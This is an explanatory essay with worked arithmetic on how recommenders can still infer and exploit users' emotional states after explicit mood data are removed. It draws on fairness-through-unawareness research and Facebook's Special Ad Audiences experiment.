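# Why recommenders can still exploit emotional state after mood data are removed

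## What removing a mood feature does and does not do

Recommenders choose which item, offer or advertisement to show a person. Online shops, music services, social networks, betting apps and advertising platforms use them. Most work from records of what people viewed, clicked, bought or skipped, and when. Some also use an explicit estimate of how the person feels, such as a mood score or a fatigue flag.

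A company could use estimates of people's moods to sell to them when they are most vulnerable. Whether deleting those estimates prevents this depends on how the system uses the behavioural data that remain. People who are exhausted or upset may shop, scroll and bet differently, and a model that predicts sales can pick up those differences without a variable named "mood".

### How a recommender chooses

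Each time a shop shows someone a product, it logs the product, the time, the person's earlier activity and what happened next. From this log, the recommender computes a user representation, a list of numbers that summarises the person's behaviour. Training sets the numbers to whatever values improve the predictions, and no engineer assigns a meaning to any of them individually. The recommender computes a similar list for each product. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual rule for narrowing down the products at first, which is to keep every item whose list is similar enough to the user's.

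Weiss, Rosenbach and Eggenberger (2025), in *Clicks Versus Conversion*, describe a plain working system at Digitec Galaxus, a Swiss online retailer with more than 25 million products. It fills a strip of up to 16 similar items on a product page. It retrieves products that tend to turn up in the same shopping sessions, filters out those that are unavailable, scores the rest by how likely the visitor is to respond, and sorts them by score. Where revenue matters as well as the number of sales, the score can be an expected value:

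score of an offer = probability that this person buys it now × value of the purchase

The recommender then shows the offer with the highest score.

ByteDance's shopping recommender, described in *OneTrans-V2* (2026), does this on a much larger scale. One neural network turns a customer's behaviour history into a context that every later stage reuses, from the first selection of a few thousand candidates to the final ranking. The history includes the customer's last action before the request, so the context can change within a single visit. Before proposing items, the model predicts a few facts about the coming interaction, including whether the customer will buy and at what value. Operators can adjust a setting that pushes the recommendations toward the outcomes the business prefers. ByteDance reports that the new system raised sales value by 9.74%.

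A conversion is an outcome that earns money, such as a purchase, a deposit or a click that an advertiser pays for. To train a model on conversions, engineers take past impressions, mark whether a conversion followed each one, and adjust the model to predict the marks as accurately as possible. The marks do not record why a conversion happened, so a lamp sold to someone who had wanted it for weeks counts the same as one sold to someone too tired to compare prices.

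A recommender's training target affects which parts of the data it relies on. Weiss and colleagues trained three versions of their scoring model, on equally large samples with the same input variables, to predict clicks, additions to the basket or purchases. They ran all three on live traffic for twelve days, alongside a baseline with no scoring model. The purchase model raised sales value more than five times as much as the click model did, with slightly fewer clicks. Behavioural similarity was the most important input in every version, but the next most important inputs differed. The click model relied on ratings and traffic, and the purchase model on sales figures and whether the visitor had seen the item before. The study covered one company for less than two weeks and did not look at mood. But if tiredness makes people buy and also leaves a trace in their behaviour, a model trained on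 purchases will tend to give weight to that trace.

Behavioural history is also worth a lot of money, so giving up a mood score costs a company far less than giving up the history. *Meta’s Generative Ads Model (GEM)* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls Meta's advertising model GEM the industry's largest foundation model for recommendation. GEM raised conversions by 18.9% and click-through rates by 12%, according to Meta's own figures, reported in *Meta says its GEM ads model lifted conversions 18.9% across its apps* (Rijo, 2026). An earlier Meta post, *From user sequences to scaling laws* (2026), credits better modelling of behaviour sequences, together with other model improvements, with 6% more conversions on Instagram and 3% more on Facebook.

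### Emotional states, and systems built to use them

An emotional state is a person's passing condition, such as low mood, stress, fatigue or excitement. *A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems* (Hasan and Bunescu, 2025) follows the psychologist Scherer in separating emotions (short, intense responses to something in particular) from moods (longer and more diffuse) and attitudes (stable likes and dislikes). Emotions and moods both count as emotional states, but attitudes, such as a fondness for a brand, do not.

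A personality trait describes how someone is in general, while an emotional state describes how they feel at a particular time. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* cites studies that measured personality as people expressed it from moment to moment. Only 18 to 33% of the variation was between people, and the rest was within the same person at different times. *Measuring affect dynamics* similarly treats a person's average feeling and its variability as separate measures. So a recommender is responding to a trait if it shows Anna certain offers because she is usually anxious, and to a state if it changes the offers on evenings when she is more anxious than usual.

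A single gloomy day is an emotional state, not a clinical condition. According to WHO's *Depression*, depressive episodes differ from ordinary changes of mood because they last most of the day, nearly every day, for at least two weeks.

Some recommenders model such states on purpose. Hasan and Bunescu reviewed 207 papers on these "affective" recommenders and found a common design with three stages:

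1. The system estimates how the user feels, from sources such as facial video, skin sensors, posts, clicks or the user's own report.
2. It tags the items with emotional qualities, for example by analysing lyrics, reviews or film trailers.
3. It retrieves candidates in the ordinary way and then re-ranks them so that items suited to the user's state move up.

Deezer's Flow Moods is one of the few recommenders that deal with moods directly. The listener picks one of six moods, and the service filters its recommendations to fit. Removing the mood estimate from a design like this has a real effect, because the re-ranking depends on it.

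In other designs, the mood feature is harder to identify. One music recommender in the survey, by Yousefian Jazi and colleagues, represents the user's "emotion" as four running averages: the number of keystrokes, how long each key is held down, the number of mouse clicks, and how long the mouse button is held down. The system stores these numbers whenever someone plays a track, and later recommends tracks that went with similar numbers. The stored data contain no named emotions, so an engineer told to remove every emotion variable could read the whole table and find only keyboard and mouse statistics.

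In a fashion study described in the survey, Piazza and colleagues collected 10,816 ratings of 64 products from 337 people and measured both mood and momentary emotion. Mood made predictions more accurate, especially for users or products with little history, while momentary emotion mainly added noise. This could be because a long history already contains some of the information the mood questionnaire measured, or because any extra variable helps when data are scarce.

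### What deletion leaves behind

Researchers who study algorithmic discrimination call the policy of leaving out a sensitive variable "fairness through unawareness". An employer follows it by removing gender from CVs before a model scores them. *Fairness in Machine Learning with Tractable Models* (2019) defines it as a prediction rule *f* that maps inputs *X* to a decision, where *X* excludes the protected attribute. This definition restricts the inputs without limiting the decisions.

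Removing a mood feature can leave proxies in the data, which are inputs that carry information about a variable the model is not given. Employers do not usually treat a first name as sensitive, for example, but *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) points out that a model can recover gender or ethnicity from it.

A single proxy would also be easy to delete. Redundant encoding, in which many inputs contain the same information, is a harder problem. Someone who has lost track of the days can still tell that it is Sunday from the quiet street, the closed bank and the neighbours at home, and hiding any one of these clues changes little. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork et al., 2011) argues that deleting the Facebook fields for a user's sex and for whom they are interested in almost surely does not hide homosexuality, because months or years of activity can contain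 the same information. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) likewise lists browsing history among the combinations of features that can reveal gender.

Leakage occurs when information about emotional state still reaches a model or its decisions after the explicit variable is removed. Suppose a shop deletes its "stressed" flag but keeps the hour of each visit and the customer's scrolling speed. If both change on evenings when the customer is stressed, and the offers change with them, information about stress has leaked into the offers.

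Some recommenders have no mood variable to remove. In January 2026, the social network X released code for a feed that ranks posts using people's past likes, replies and shares. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, the company had removed every input designed by hand. A ban on mood variables would change nothing in a system built that way.

### Present, used and harmful

A recommender's other inputs may still contain information about mood after the mood feature is removed. Whether the recommender uses that information to choose offers, and whether that use harms people, are separate questions that each need their own evidence.

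*Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) develops a version of this distinction from the case of Target, the American department store, which drew criticism in 2012 for predicting from purchase histories which customers were pregnant and marketing baby products to them. In the paper's variations on the case, a retailer might learn of a pregnancy from its pharmacy's prescription records, or infer it from purchases, and advertise accordingly. Another retailer has the same purchase data and could infer pregnancy, but doesn't, and advertises products unrelated to it. The last retailer infers pregnancy and targets pregnant customers, but hides this by sending the same advertisements to other people who will never look at them. Pregnancy and advertisements are then uncorrelated across all its customers, even though the retailer uses the inference to decide who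 gets which advertisements.

Their definition therefore requires that some intermediate result inside the program be strongly associated with the protected information and causally affect the output. They grade both the association and the effect from 0 to 1. They leave it to human judgement whether a given use is acceptable, since a lender, for example, may have good reason to use income even when it is a proxy for health.

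To test whether a recommender's user representation contains information about mood, researchers need to match people's data with their actual moods, measured for instance by questionnaire. They can then train a probe, a separate model that tries to predict mood from the representation. If the probe does better than chance on people it was not trained on, the information is present, but this result does not show whether any offer depends on it.

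Establishing the second claim requires an intervention, which means changing the part of the representation that carries mood, holding the rest fixed, and checking whether the recommender picks different offers. Correlation is not enough. The Target variants show one reason, and another is that tired people may be online later, when everyone gets different offers. Datta and colleagues assumed a cooperative operator and could trace use inside decision trees, random forests and linear models, whose parts an auditor can examine one at a time. A large neural network that processes years of behaviour is much harder to examine this way.

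Showing harm requires evidence of what people bought in that emotional state, whether they would have bought it without any offer, and whether they still thought it was a good purchase afterwards.

### What counts as exploitation

A recommender exploits a person's emotional state when it shows an offer that is profitable because that state makes them accept what they would refuse when calm. A state-contingent policy, meaning a rule whose choices in fact change with the person's emotional state, is exploitative if it steers people toward such offers, even if nobody at the company intends it.

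The definition assumes that a purchase does not always show what the buyer wants. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue this in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* with the example of a party guest who keeps emptying a bowl of snacks. The host can conclude that the guest wants more, or that the guest would be grateful if someone moved the bowl out of reach. In their model, a person has an impulsive self and a long-run self, and the long-run self's preferences count as the real ones.

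That last step is open to dispute. People in distress have needs that calm people lack, and someone who orders a takeaway on a miserable evening may be looking after themselves sensibly. A person's refusal when calm therefore counts only if they are judging the offer as made in that situation. Many people, when calm, would approve of ordering a takeaway on a bad day, but very few would approve of taking out a high-interest loan at two in the morning.

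Many uses of mood pass this test easily. Hasan and Bunescu mention calming content after a stressful event, relaxing music at the end of a hard day, and a teaching system that gives simpler material to learners in a poor mood. A music service that switches to quieter songs for a stressed listener may rely on the same signal as a betting app that offers a bonus to someone chasing losses, so a rule that forbade all use of the signal would stop both.

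### The case for deleting mood variables anyway

Deleting mood data is still useful. A company that does not store mood scores cannot leak them, sell them or hand them over. *EU law and emotion data* (2023) describes such data as private and intimate, and warns that processing it can lead to manipulation and discrimination. Deletion helps even if the recommender still responds to mood through other inputs, because a readable record that a named person was despondent on 3 March is a risk in itself.

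Deletion also makes deliberate targeting harder. *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (2024) describes targeting consumers' emotional states as a prevalent industry practice, sold under names such as "emotion analytics". A marketing employee can build a campaign for stressed customers in an afternoon if the database has a stress field. Once that field is deleted, someone first has to work out how to infer stress from other data, which takes effort and leaves traces that colleagues or regulators can find.

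Removing a mood feature is also easy to verify, because an auditor can confirm from a list of inputs that the variable is missing. The Alan Turing Institute's *Attribute Removal (Fairness Through Unawareness)* lists a clear audit trail among the method's uses, but warns that finding every proxy is practically impossible. The check is quick because it covers only the inputs, so a shop can pass it while still making the same offers to exhausted customers.

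## A shop that never sees mood: a worked example

This example uses an imaginary shop to calculate how much a recommender can still earn from people's moods after the mood score is removed. Visitors are either calm or depleted, meaning too tired or upset to weigh up a purchase properly. Depleted people make 20% of visits.

Each visitor sees one of two offers. The ordinary offer is a household item at its usual price, and the impulse offer is a gadget with a ten-minute countdown and no refunds. The shop makes €10 on each sale. The household item is bought by 5% of both calm and depleted visitors, so it earns €0.50 per showing on average. The gadget is bought by 2% of calm visitors and 12% of depleted visitors, so on average it earns €0.20 per showing to a calm visitor and €1.20 to a depleted one.

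Suppose also that depleted visitors would buy the gadget at the 2% rate on a calmer day. Then ten of every twelve gadgets they buy are sold only because of their state, so offering them the gadget is exploitation in the sense defined above.

### What the mood score was worth

With a reliable mood score, the shop gives calm visitors the ordinary offer and depleted visitors the impulse offer:

0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 1.20 = €0.64 per visit

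Without information about its visitors, the shop has to make them all the same offer. The impulse offer would earn 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 1.20 = €0.40 per visit, so the shop chooses the ordinary offer, which earns €0.50. Knowing mood is therefore worth €0.14 per visit.

Most shops would have some evidence about whether a visitor is depleted, but no certainty. If *p* is the probability that a visitor is depleted, the impulse offer earns €0.20 + €1.00 × *p* on average, which is more than €0.50 whenever *p* is above 0.30. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, explains that the best decision rules generally work this way, comparing the expected outcome, given the evidence, with a threshold that depends on the payoffs. The average visitor to this shop has a *p* of 0.20, so the offer changes only if the evidence raises *p* above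 0.30.

### Three signals in place of the score

The shop now deletes its mood score but keeps three yes/no signals from its ordinary logs: whether the visit is late at night, whether the visitor scrolls fast, and whether the visitor types slowly. Real retailers can collect data this detailed. In January 2025, US Federal Trade Commission staff published early findings from documents the agency had ordered pricing and consulting firms to hand over. They found that retailers can track mouse movements and products left in baskets, and can use this data to tailor prices.

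Each of the shop's signals is right 80% of the time, so it fires in 80% of depleted visits and 20% of calm ones. The signals are independent given the state. Among depleted visitors, for example, those who scroll fast are no more likely than the others to type slowly.

Bayes' rule, which is easiest to apply with odds, gives the probability that a visitor is depleted. Before any evidence, the odds that a visitor is depleted are 1 to 4. Each signal is four times as likely to fire in a depleted visit as in a calm one, so the odds are multiplied by 4 for each signal that fires and divided by 4 for each that does not. If two fire and one does not, the odds become ¼ × 4 × 4 ÷ 4 = 1, which is a probability of 50%.

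| Signals that fire | Share of visits | Probability that the visitor is depleted | Impulse offer earns | Ordinary offer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 0.4% | €0.20 | €0.50 |
| One | 32.6% | 5.9% | €0.26 | €0.50 |
| Two | 15.4% | 50.0% | €0.70 | €0.50 |
| Three | 10.9% | 94.1% | €1.14 | €0.50 |

The best policy is to show the impulse offer when two or more signals fire. A depleted visitor then sees it with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%, and a calm visitor with probability 0.2³ + 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 10.4%. Compared with showing everyone the ordinary offer, the shop gains €0.70 for each depleted visitor who sees the impulse offer and loses €0.30 for each calm one:

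0.50 + 0.2 × 0.896 × 0.70 − 0.8 × 0.104 × 0.30 = €0.60 per visit

The shop has recovered about €0.10 of the €0.14 that knowing mood was worth, or 72%.

Deleting the mood score costs the shop 28% of its extra profit, but it helps depleted visitors proportionally less, since their gadget purchases fall by only about 10%. Out of 1,000 visits, 200 are from depleted people. With the mood score, all 200 see the impulse offer and buy 24 gadgets. With the three signals, 179 of them see it and buy 21 or 22. The offer now also reaches 83 calm people.

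In some systems, deletion makes things worse for the people it should protect. In *Ignorance isn't bliss*, Reid and O'Callaghan simulated a hiring system that used applicants' experience and gender. Women made up 27% of the people it selected, but 17% after the researchers deleted gender and retrained the model. The simulated women tended to have less experience, and the original model had used gender to correct for this. The retrained model could no longer make that correction, yet it still had a proxy for gender, because experience alone predicted gender with 66% weighted accuracy. Similarly, a shop that used its mood score to keep impulse offers away from depleted visitors would end that protection by deleting the score.

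### How a model learns the policy from sales

Nobody at the shop needs to do these calculations, or even to think about mood. The general formula behind the table is:

E[r | x, a] = Σₛ p(s | x) · r(s, a)

*r* is what the shop earns, *x* is the set of signals it observes, *a* is the offer and *s* is the visitor's hidden state. The left-hand side is the average earnings from offer *a* among visits with signals *x*. The right-hand side is the sum, over all states, of each state's probability given the signals multiplied by what the offer earns in that state. For the impulse offer after two signals, this is 0.5 × 1.20 + 0.5 × 0.20 = €0.70.

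Mood appears only on the right-hand side, and the shop can estimate the left-hand side by counting sales. Suppose it chooses offers by coin toss for 100,000 visits. Exactly two signals will fire in about 15,360 of them, and about 7,680 of those visitors will see each offer. Roughly 538 will buy the gadget and 384 the household item. A model trained only to predict earnings from a log of these visits learns to show the gadget when two signals fire. The log contains signals, offers and sales, but not mood. A log of clicks would have the same effect if depleted visitors clicked on the gadget more often.

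Three signals and two offers give only sixteen averages to estimate. A real recommender has far too many combinations of inputs to estimate each average separately, so it fits a model that approximates them. *Classification* notes that machine learning can build classifiers for sensitive attributes "without explicitly being asked to", because doing so improves accuracy.

*A Direct Approach for Handling Contextual Bandits with Latent State Dynamics* (Li and Stoltz, 2026) derives a more general version of the formula. A contextual bandit is a learning problem in which a system observes a context, picks an action, and finds out the reward for that action only. The shop therefore has to try the impulse offer on some visitors before a model can learn when the offer is profitable. Li and Stoltz add a hidden state that changes over time, such as an economy moving between growth and crisis, and let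 the reward depend on both the context and the state. Late-night visitors to the shop might buy more gadgets just because their children are in bed. A model trained on sales would combine that effect with the effect of depletion, and its predictions alone would not show how much each contributed.

Experiments provide evidence that neural networks trained only on rewards learn to track hidden states. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, studied networks that process observations in sequence and keep a memory between steps. In one task, a clue at the start of a corridor showed a simulated agent which way to turn for treasure at the far end, and the agent had to remember it until it reached the junction. In another, the agent had to climb a mountain using only noisy readings of its altitude. Training rewarded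 the networks for doing well at the task, not for estimating the agent's position.

The researchers calculated or approximated the probabilities that Bayes' rule would assign to each possible situation, then measured how much information the networks' memories held about those probabilities. The amount increased during training, and networks that held more tended to score higher. The tasks were small simulations in which the hidden states strongly affected the score, so the results show that such learning can happen, but not how much of it happens in a commercial recommender.

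The shop's sales records also contain information about mood. *Adaptive Exploration for Latent-State Bandits* (2026) notes that when a hidden state changes slowly, the last action and its reward are a useful proxy for the current state. Suppose the shop shows the gadget to a visitor it knows nothing about, and the visitor buys it. Depleted people are six times as likely as others to do this, so the probability that the visitor is depleted rises from 20% to 60%. If the state lasts until the next page and the visitor is still willing to spend, a second impulse offer is worth €0.80. Removing this signal would be harder than removing scrolling and typing logs, because the shop needs to record its sales.

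### Why many weak signals add up

A company might respond by deleting the signals as well. If the shop removes one of the three, its best policy is to show the impulse offer only when both remaining signals fire, which happens in 64% of depleted visits and 4% of calm ones. The shop then earns €0.58 per visit and recovers 57% of the value of knowing mood.

Removing another signal lowers the shop's earnings again but exposes more depleted people to the impulse offer. When the one remaining signal fires, the visitor has a 50% chance of being depleted, so the shop shows the offer every time. The offer now reaches 80% of depleted visitors and 20% of calm ones, and the shop recovers 46%. So a fall in the recommender's profits does not prove that vulnerable customers are safer.

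If the three signals are replaced with 25 much weaker ones, each right only 60% of the time, any one of them is useless to the shop on its own. When it fires, it multiplies the odds of depletion by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, which raises the probability from 20% to 27%. That is still below the 30% threshold, so the visitor gets the ordinary offer either way. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) discusses the general point, which goes back to the economists Radner and Stiglitz, that information is worthless if it does not shift a decision-maker's beliefs far enough to change the choice. An auditor who tested each signal as the shop's only input would conclude that all 25 were harmless.

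If the shop uses just two of these signals and both fire, the probability that the shopper is depleted rises to 36%, and the impulse offer becomes the better choice. With all 25 signals, the best policy is to show the impulse offer when at least 14 fire, which happens in about 73% of depleted visits and 8% of calm ones. This policy recovers about 60% of the value of knowing the shopper's mood.

| What the shop has | Depleted visitors who see the impulse offer | Calm visitors who see it | Earnings per visit | Value of mood recovered |
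|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mood score | 100% | 0% | €0.64 | 100% |
| Three signals, 80% right | 89.6% | 10.4% | €0.60 | 72% |
| Two signals, 80% right | 64% | 4% | €0.58 | 57% |
| One signal, 80% right | 80% | 20% | €0.56 | 46% |
| 100 signals, 60% right | 97% | 2% | €0.63 | 94% |
| 25 signals, 60% right | 73% | 8% | €0.58 | 60% |
| One signal, 60% right | 0% | 0% | €0.50 | 0% |

Weak signals add up because their errors partly cancel out. On average, 15 of the 25 signals fire in a depleted visit and 10 in a calm one. The standard deviation is about 2.4, so the two kinds of visit overlap but are mostly distinguishable. With 100 signals, the averages are 60 and 40. The gap is four times as large, but the standard deviation only doubles, to 4.9.

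The problem is also hard to fix by deleting signals when there are many of them. Removing one of the three strong signals reduced the value recovered from 72% to 57%, but removing one of the 25 weak ones reduced it only from 59.9% to 59.1%.

The same arithmetic explains why a browsing history can reveal gender. *Classification* notes that visits to pinterest.com, on their own, had only a small correlation with being female in the United States. It concludes that after the sensitive attribute is removed, a model will find a redundant encoding of it and end up essentially equivalent to the original. In the shop, this is nearly true with 100 weak signals, but with three strong ones more than a quarter of the value is lost.

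### Three conditions, and what happens without them

Information about mood leads the shop to target depleted visitors only if three conditions hold:

1. The remaining data contain information about the visitor's state.
2. At least one offer earns different amounts in different states.
3. The difference is large enough to change which offer comes first, at a probability of depletion that the data can actually produce.

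Strümke, Slavkovik and Stachl (2023) describe a similar mechanism in *Against Algorithmic Exploitation of Human Vulnerabilities*. They argue that a system can exploit a vulnerability automatically when the person's condition becomes entangled with what the system optimises. Their example is a social network that maximises engagement. If depressed users engage more with sad and hopeless posts, the network shows them more of these, which may deepen the depression. The same process is harmless when it shows someone increasingly specific taco recipes.

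Strümke and colleagues point out that no model can extract information that its inputs do not contain. The shop's figures also depend heavily on the assumption that its signals are independent given the state. Someone using a phone with one hand in bed may type slowly and scroll fast at a late hour without being depleted, so all three signals can have a single cause. If the three strong signals always agreed, the second and third would add no information beyond the first, and the shop would recover 46% instead of 72%. If they were copies of one another in half of all visits and independent in the rest, it would recover about 59%. Twenty-five weak signals that were all copies of one another would recover nothing.

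Clemen and Winkler (1985) found in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of information sources with correlated errors is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each additional source can fall very quickly. So the number of inputs a recommender uses is a poor guide to how much it can infer about mood. A thousand columns that all reflect the time of day may reveal less than a few columns about different kinds of behaviour.

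Suppose instead that the gadget earns €0.40 from both calm and depleted visitors. A visitor who shows all three signals still has a 94% probability of being depleted, and a probe would find as much information about mood as before. But the impulse offer now earns €0.40 in every row of the first table, so the shop never shows it, and the leaked information has no effect on the offers.

A network may even discard some information it doesn't need. Lambrechts and colleagues added hidden variables unrelated to the reward, along with noisy observations of them. The networks' memories held less information about these variables as training went on, though some remained.

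In practice, equal payoffs are probably rare for clicks and purchases. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that behavioural data disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions, so algorithms trained on them learn patterns of reactive behaviour more than reflective behaviour. This general argument about digital platforms does not establish how much more a particular product sells to people in a particular mood.

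An offer's payoff can vary with mood without changing which offer earns the shop most. If the gadget earned an average of €0.20 from each calm visitor and €0.45 from each depleted one, depleted visitors would be more than twice as likely to buy it. The ordinary offer would still earn more from both groups, at €0.50 per visitor, so even a perfect mood score would not increase the shop's earnings.

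The ranking is more likely to change when the shop has more products to choose from. A shop with two offers may have nothing that sells especially well to depleted people, but a shop with millions of products very likely does. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2025) reach a related conclusion in *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*, using a mathematical model of a platform that learns which products look better than they are. In the model, users lose out when the misleading appeal lasts a long time, and a platform with more products can show them more low-quality but attractive ones. The model concerns the products' appeal rather than the users' moods.

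The three conditions explain how a shop can keep singling out depleted people after deleting its mood score, but a shop can also harm them without singling them out. Supermarkets put sweets next to the till for all customers, and tired parents may buy more of them. The same could happen in the imaginary shop if the gadget earned €2.00 from each depleted visitor instead of €1.20. With no information about visitors, the shop would do best by showing the gadget to everyone, which would earn €0.56 per visit. With the three signals, it would show the gadget to 89.6% of depleted visitors and 10.4% of calm ones. Deleting the signals would therefore put the gadget in front of more people in both groups.

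## Facebook's ad audiences without sex, age or postcode

In 2019 Facebook removed age, gender and several other fields from a tool that advertisers use to find new customers, but only for housing, job and credit advertisements. The original tool stayed in use for other advertisements, so outside researchers could run both versions and compare them. This comparison is the clearest of the few public experiments that measure the effect of removing such fields from a large working system.

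The original tool is Lookalike Audiences. An advertiser uploads a list of people, such as its existing customers, with their email addresses or phone numbers. Facebook matches the list to accounts and finds other users who share "common qualities" with the people on the list. The advertiser chooses the size of the new audience, from 1% to 10% of a country's population.

In March 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance and other groups sued Facebook for letting landlords and estate agents exclude protected groups from housing advertisements. They settled a year later. Facebook agreed that, for housing, employment and credit advertisements, its Lookalike Audiences tool would ignore age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, postcode and whom a user is "interested in". The tool could still consider country, region, profession and field of study, and it still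 compared people's online behaviour. Facebook named this version Special Ad Audiences.

### The same list through both tools

Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, built source lists from public voter records, which give each voter's gender and age and, in North Carolina, race. To test gender, they drew lists of 10,000 New York voters, ranging from no men to all men. They put each list through both tools and showed the resulting audiences the same bland advertisement for Google's search engine. They could use the same advertisement with both tools because Facebook did not check whether advertisements labelled as housing, credit or employment were labelled correctly. Facebook's reports to advertisers gave the gender and age range of the people who saw it.

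From the all-female list, the old tool's audience was 96.1% female (given elsewhere in the paper as "over 97%") and the new tool's was 91.2% female. From the all-male list, the old tool delivered to an audience that was over 99% male, and the new tool to one that was over 95% male. Deleting the fields removed only about a tenth of the skew towards women, measured from an even split.

When given a list that was half male, the old tool produced an audience about 70% male, so an even split is not quite the right baseline. Sapiezynski and colleagues suspect that the skew came from competition from other advertisers, or from the system that decides which members of an audience see an advertisement. Either would affect both tools equally, so comparing the tools is more reliable than relying on any single percentage.

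The results for age were similar. From source lists of voters aged 18 to 24, both tools produced audiences with an average age of about 22. From lists of voters aged 65 and over, they produced audiences with average ages between 57 and 63. In the older groups, the new tool's audiences were slightly closer in age to the typical Facebook user.

Facebook does not tell advertisers the race of the people they reach, so the researchers had to infer it from Facebook's estimates of how many people a campaign could reach in a day. They requested this estimate for an audience, then again after excluding a list of 900,000 North Carolina voters of one race. The drop showed roughly what share of those voters the audience contained.

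| Source list | Tool | Share of Black voters included | Share of white voters included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Black voters | Special Ad | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White voters | Lookalike | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| White voters | Special Ad | 10.4% | 35.8% |

In this run, the gap between Black and white voters was no smaller with the new tool. When Sapiezynski and colleagues repeated the procedure with 20 new source lists for each race, the gap persisted but was slightly smaller than with the old tool. They call the result suggestive, not conclusive, because most people in these audiences did not appear in the voter records. The same method showed a weaker skew by political party.

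They also tested the tool as an employer might use it, with Facebook as the employer. They generated every address of two to five letters ending in @fb.com, about 12.4 million, and Facebook matched 11,000 of them to accounts. When they sent a job advertisement to a Special Ad audience built from this list, 88% of the people who received it were men, compared with 54% for an audience built from random phone numbers. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48% of the audience based on Facebook addresses and 15% of the one based on random numbers. An employer who chose this tool to avoid discriminating would have advertised mainly to people like its current staff.

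The tool worked as intended, finding people who resembled those on the list, and Sapiezynski and colleagues do not accuse Facebook of building it badly or breaking the settlement. A conversion model similarly looks for people who resemble the past buyers in its records.

### Why the skew survived

The advertisement was the same throughout and only the source lists differed, yet the new tool's audiences ranged from 91% female to over 95% male. The remaining data must therefore have contained a good deal of information about gender, though the experiment cannot show which data did. Eight years earlier, Dwork and colleagues had given the reason, arguing that a long record of activity can encode a deleted profile field many times over.

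Unawareness still appealed to regulators in August 2019, when the US Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed a new defence for companies whose models had discriminatory effects. A company could show that its model predicted something legitimate, such as credit risk, and that the inputs did not rely in any material part on close proxies for protected groups. Sapiezynski and colleagues argue that their results show this approach is flawed. A company with many weak proxies, like the 25 signals in the imaginary shop, might pass such a test if the examiner checked each one separately.

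Leaving out the attribute can still reduce disparities, as it did slightly at Facebook. Höltgen and Oliver (2025) argue in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* that researchers have dismissed the policy too quickly. Their analysis concentrates on logistic regression, a common method that converts a weighted score for each person into a probability. If group membership is an input, the model can subtract a fixed amount from the score of everyone in the disadvantaged group. Suppose an applicant's other details give a 55% chance of success and the threshold for acceptance is 50%. Subtracting 0.5 from the score lowers the probability to about 43%, and the applicant is rejected. When many applicants are near the threshold, the gap in acceptance rates between groups can exceed the gap in their actual success rates.

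Models with nearly equal accuracy can treat groups quite differently, so a company may be able to switch to one without the protected attribute while losing little accuracy. Höltgen and Oliver report such cases in several datasets and in a real programme that assigned unemployed people to job training. But in Reid and O'Callaghan's simulated hiring system, deleting gender left women worse off. The effect of deleting an attribute depends on how the model used it, so someone has to measure that effect in each system.

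### Having a proxy and using one

Saying that postcode is a proxy for race is different from saying that a bank uses postcode as a proxy for race. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) found that researchers had based competing definitions on both claims. The loosest definition counts anything that correlates with the protected attribute as a proxy, which is far too broad. For example, a genetic test for the sickle-cell variant correlates with race, but someone who uses it to predict sickle cell anaemia is hardly using it as a substitute for race.

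In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) apply the definition from their privacy work to discrimination. They imagine a bank that lends in two mostly white postcodes and two mostly Black ones. If the bank refuses everyone from the Black postcodes, it uses postcode as a proxy for race. If it accepts everyone from one white and one Black postcode, perhaps because both are suburbs, it isn't using a proxy for race, although it could infer applicants' race from the same data. Another bank hides its use of race, much as the retailer in their earlier example hid its use of pregnancy. It approves people from the white postcodes who are interested in a loan and people from the Black postcodes who are not, and who will probably turn it down. If half of each group is interested, approval rates are equal.

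As in the privacy work, the test looks for an intermediate result *X* inside the model that is both associated with the protected attribute *Z* and influential on the decision. The association has to hold in both directions:

association = 1 − [H(X | Z) + H(Z | X)] / H(X, Z)

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(X | Z) is the uncertainty about *X* that remains once *Z* is known, and H(X, Z) is the uncertainty about the pair. The association is 1 if each determines the other and 0 if they are unrelated. Requiring the association to hold in both directions narrows the search to the part of an input that matches the attribute. For example, a full postcode may reveal a person's race, but not the other way around. Race and whether the postcode is one of the two Black postcodes can each determine the other.

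To measure influence, the auditor replaces one person's intermediate result with that of a randomly chosen person, keeps everything else about the first person the same, and counts how often the decision changes. At the bank that refuses the Black postcodes, the decision changes half the time if half the applicants live there. At the bank that lends to the suburbs, the auditor would find no intermediate result that both matched race and changed decisions. A result counts as proxy use only if its match with race and its influence both exceed minimums the auditor has set.

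Datta and colleagues also prove that no definition of proxy use based only on a model's inputs and outputs can satisfy four reasonable requirements at once. One is that replacing an input with a calculation that reproduces it should not make proxy use disappear. Another is that a model whose inputs are unrelated to the protected attribute should not count as using it. A proxy's effect can cancel out when the model's steps are merged into a single function, so their test has to examine the individual steps.

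Sapiezynski and colleagues showed that the outcome of Facebook's tool was associated with a protected attribute that the tool did not receive. Tschantz calls this a "bottom line impact". Outsiders could not inspect the tool's internal computations, and the study did not isolate one that stood for gender.

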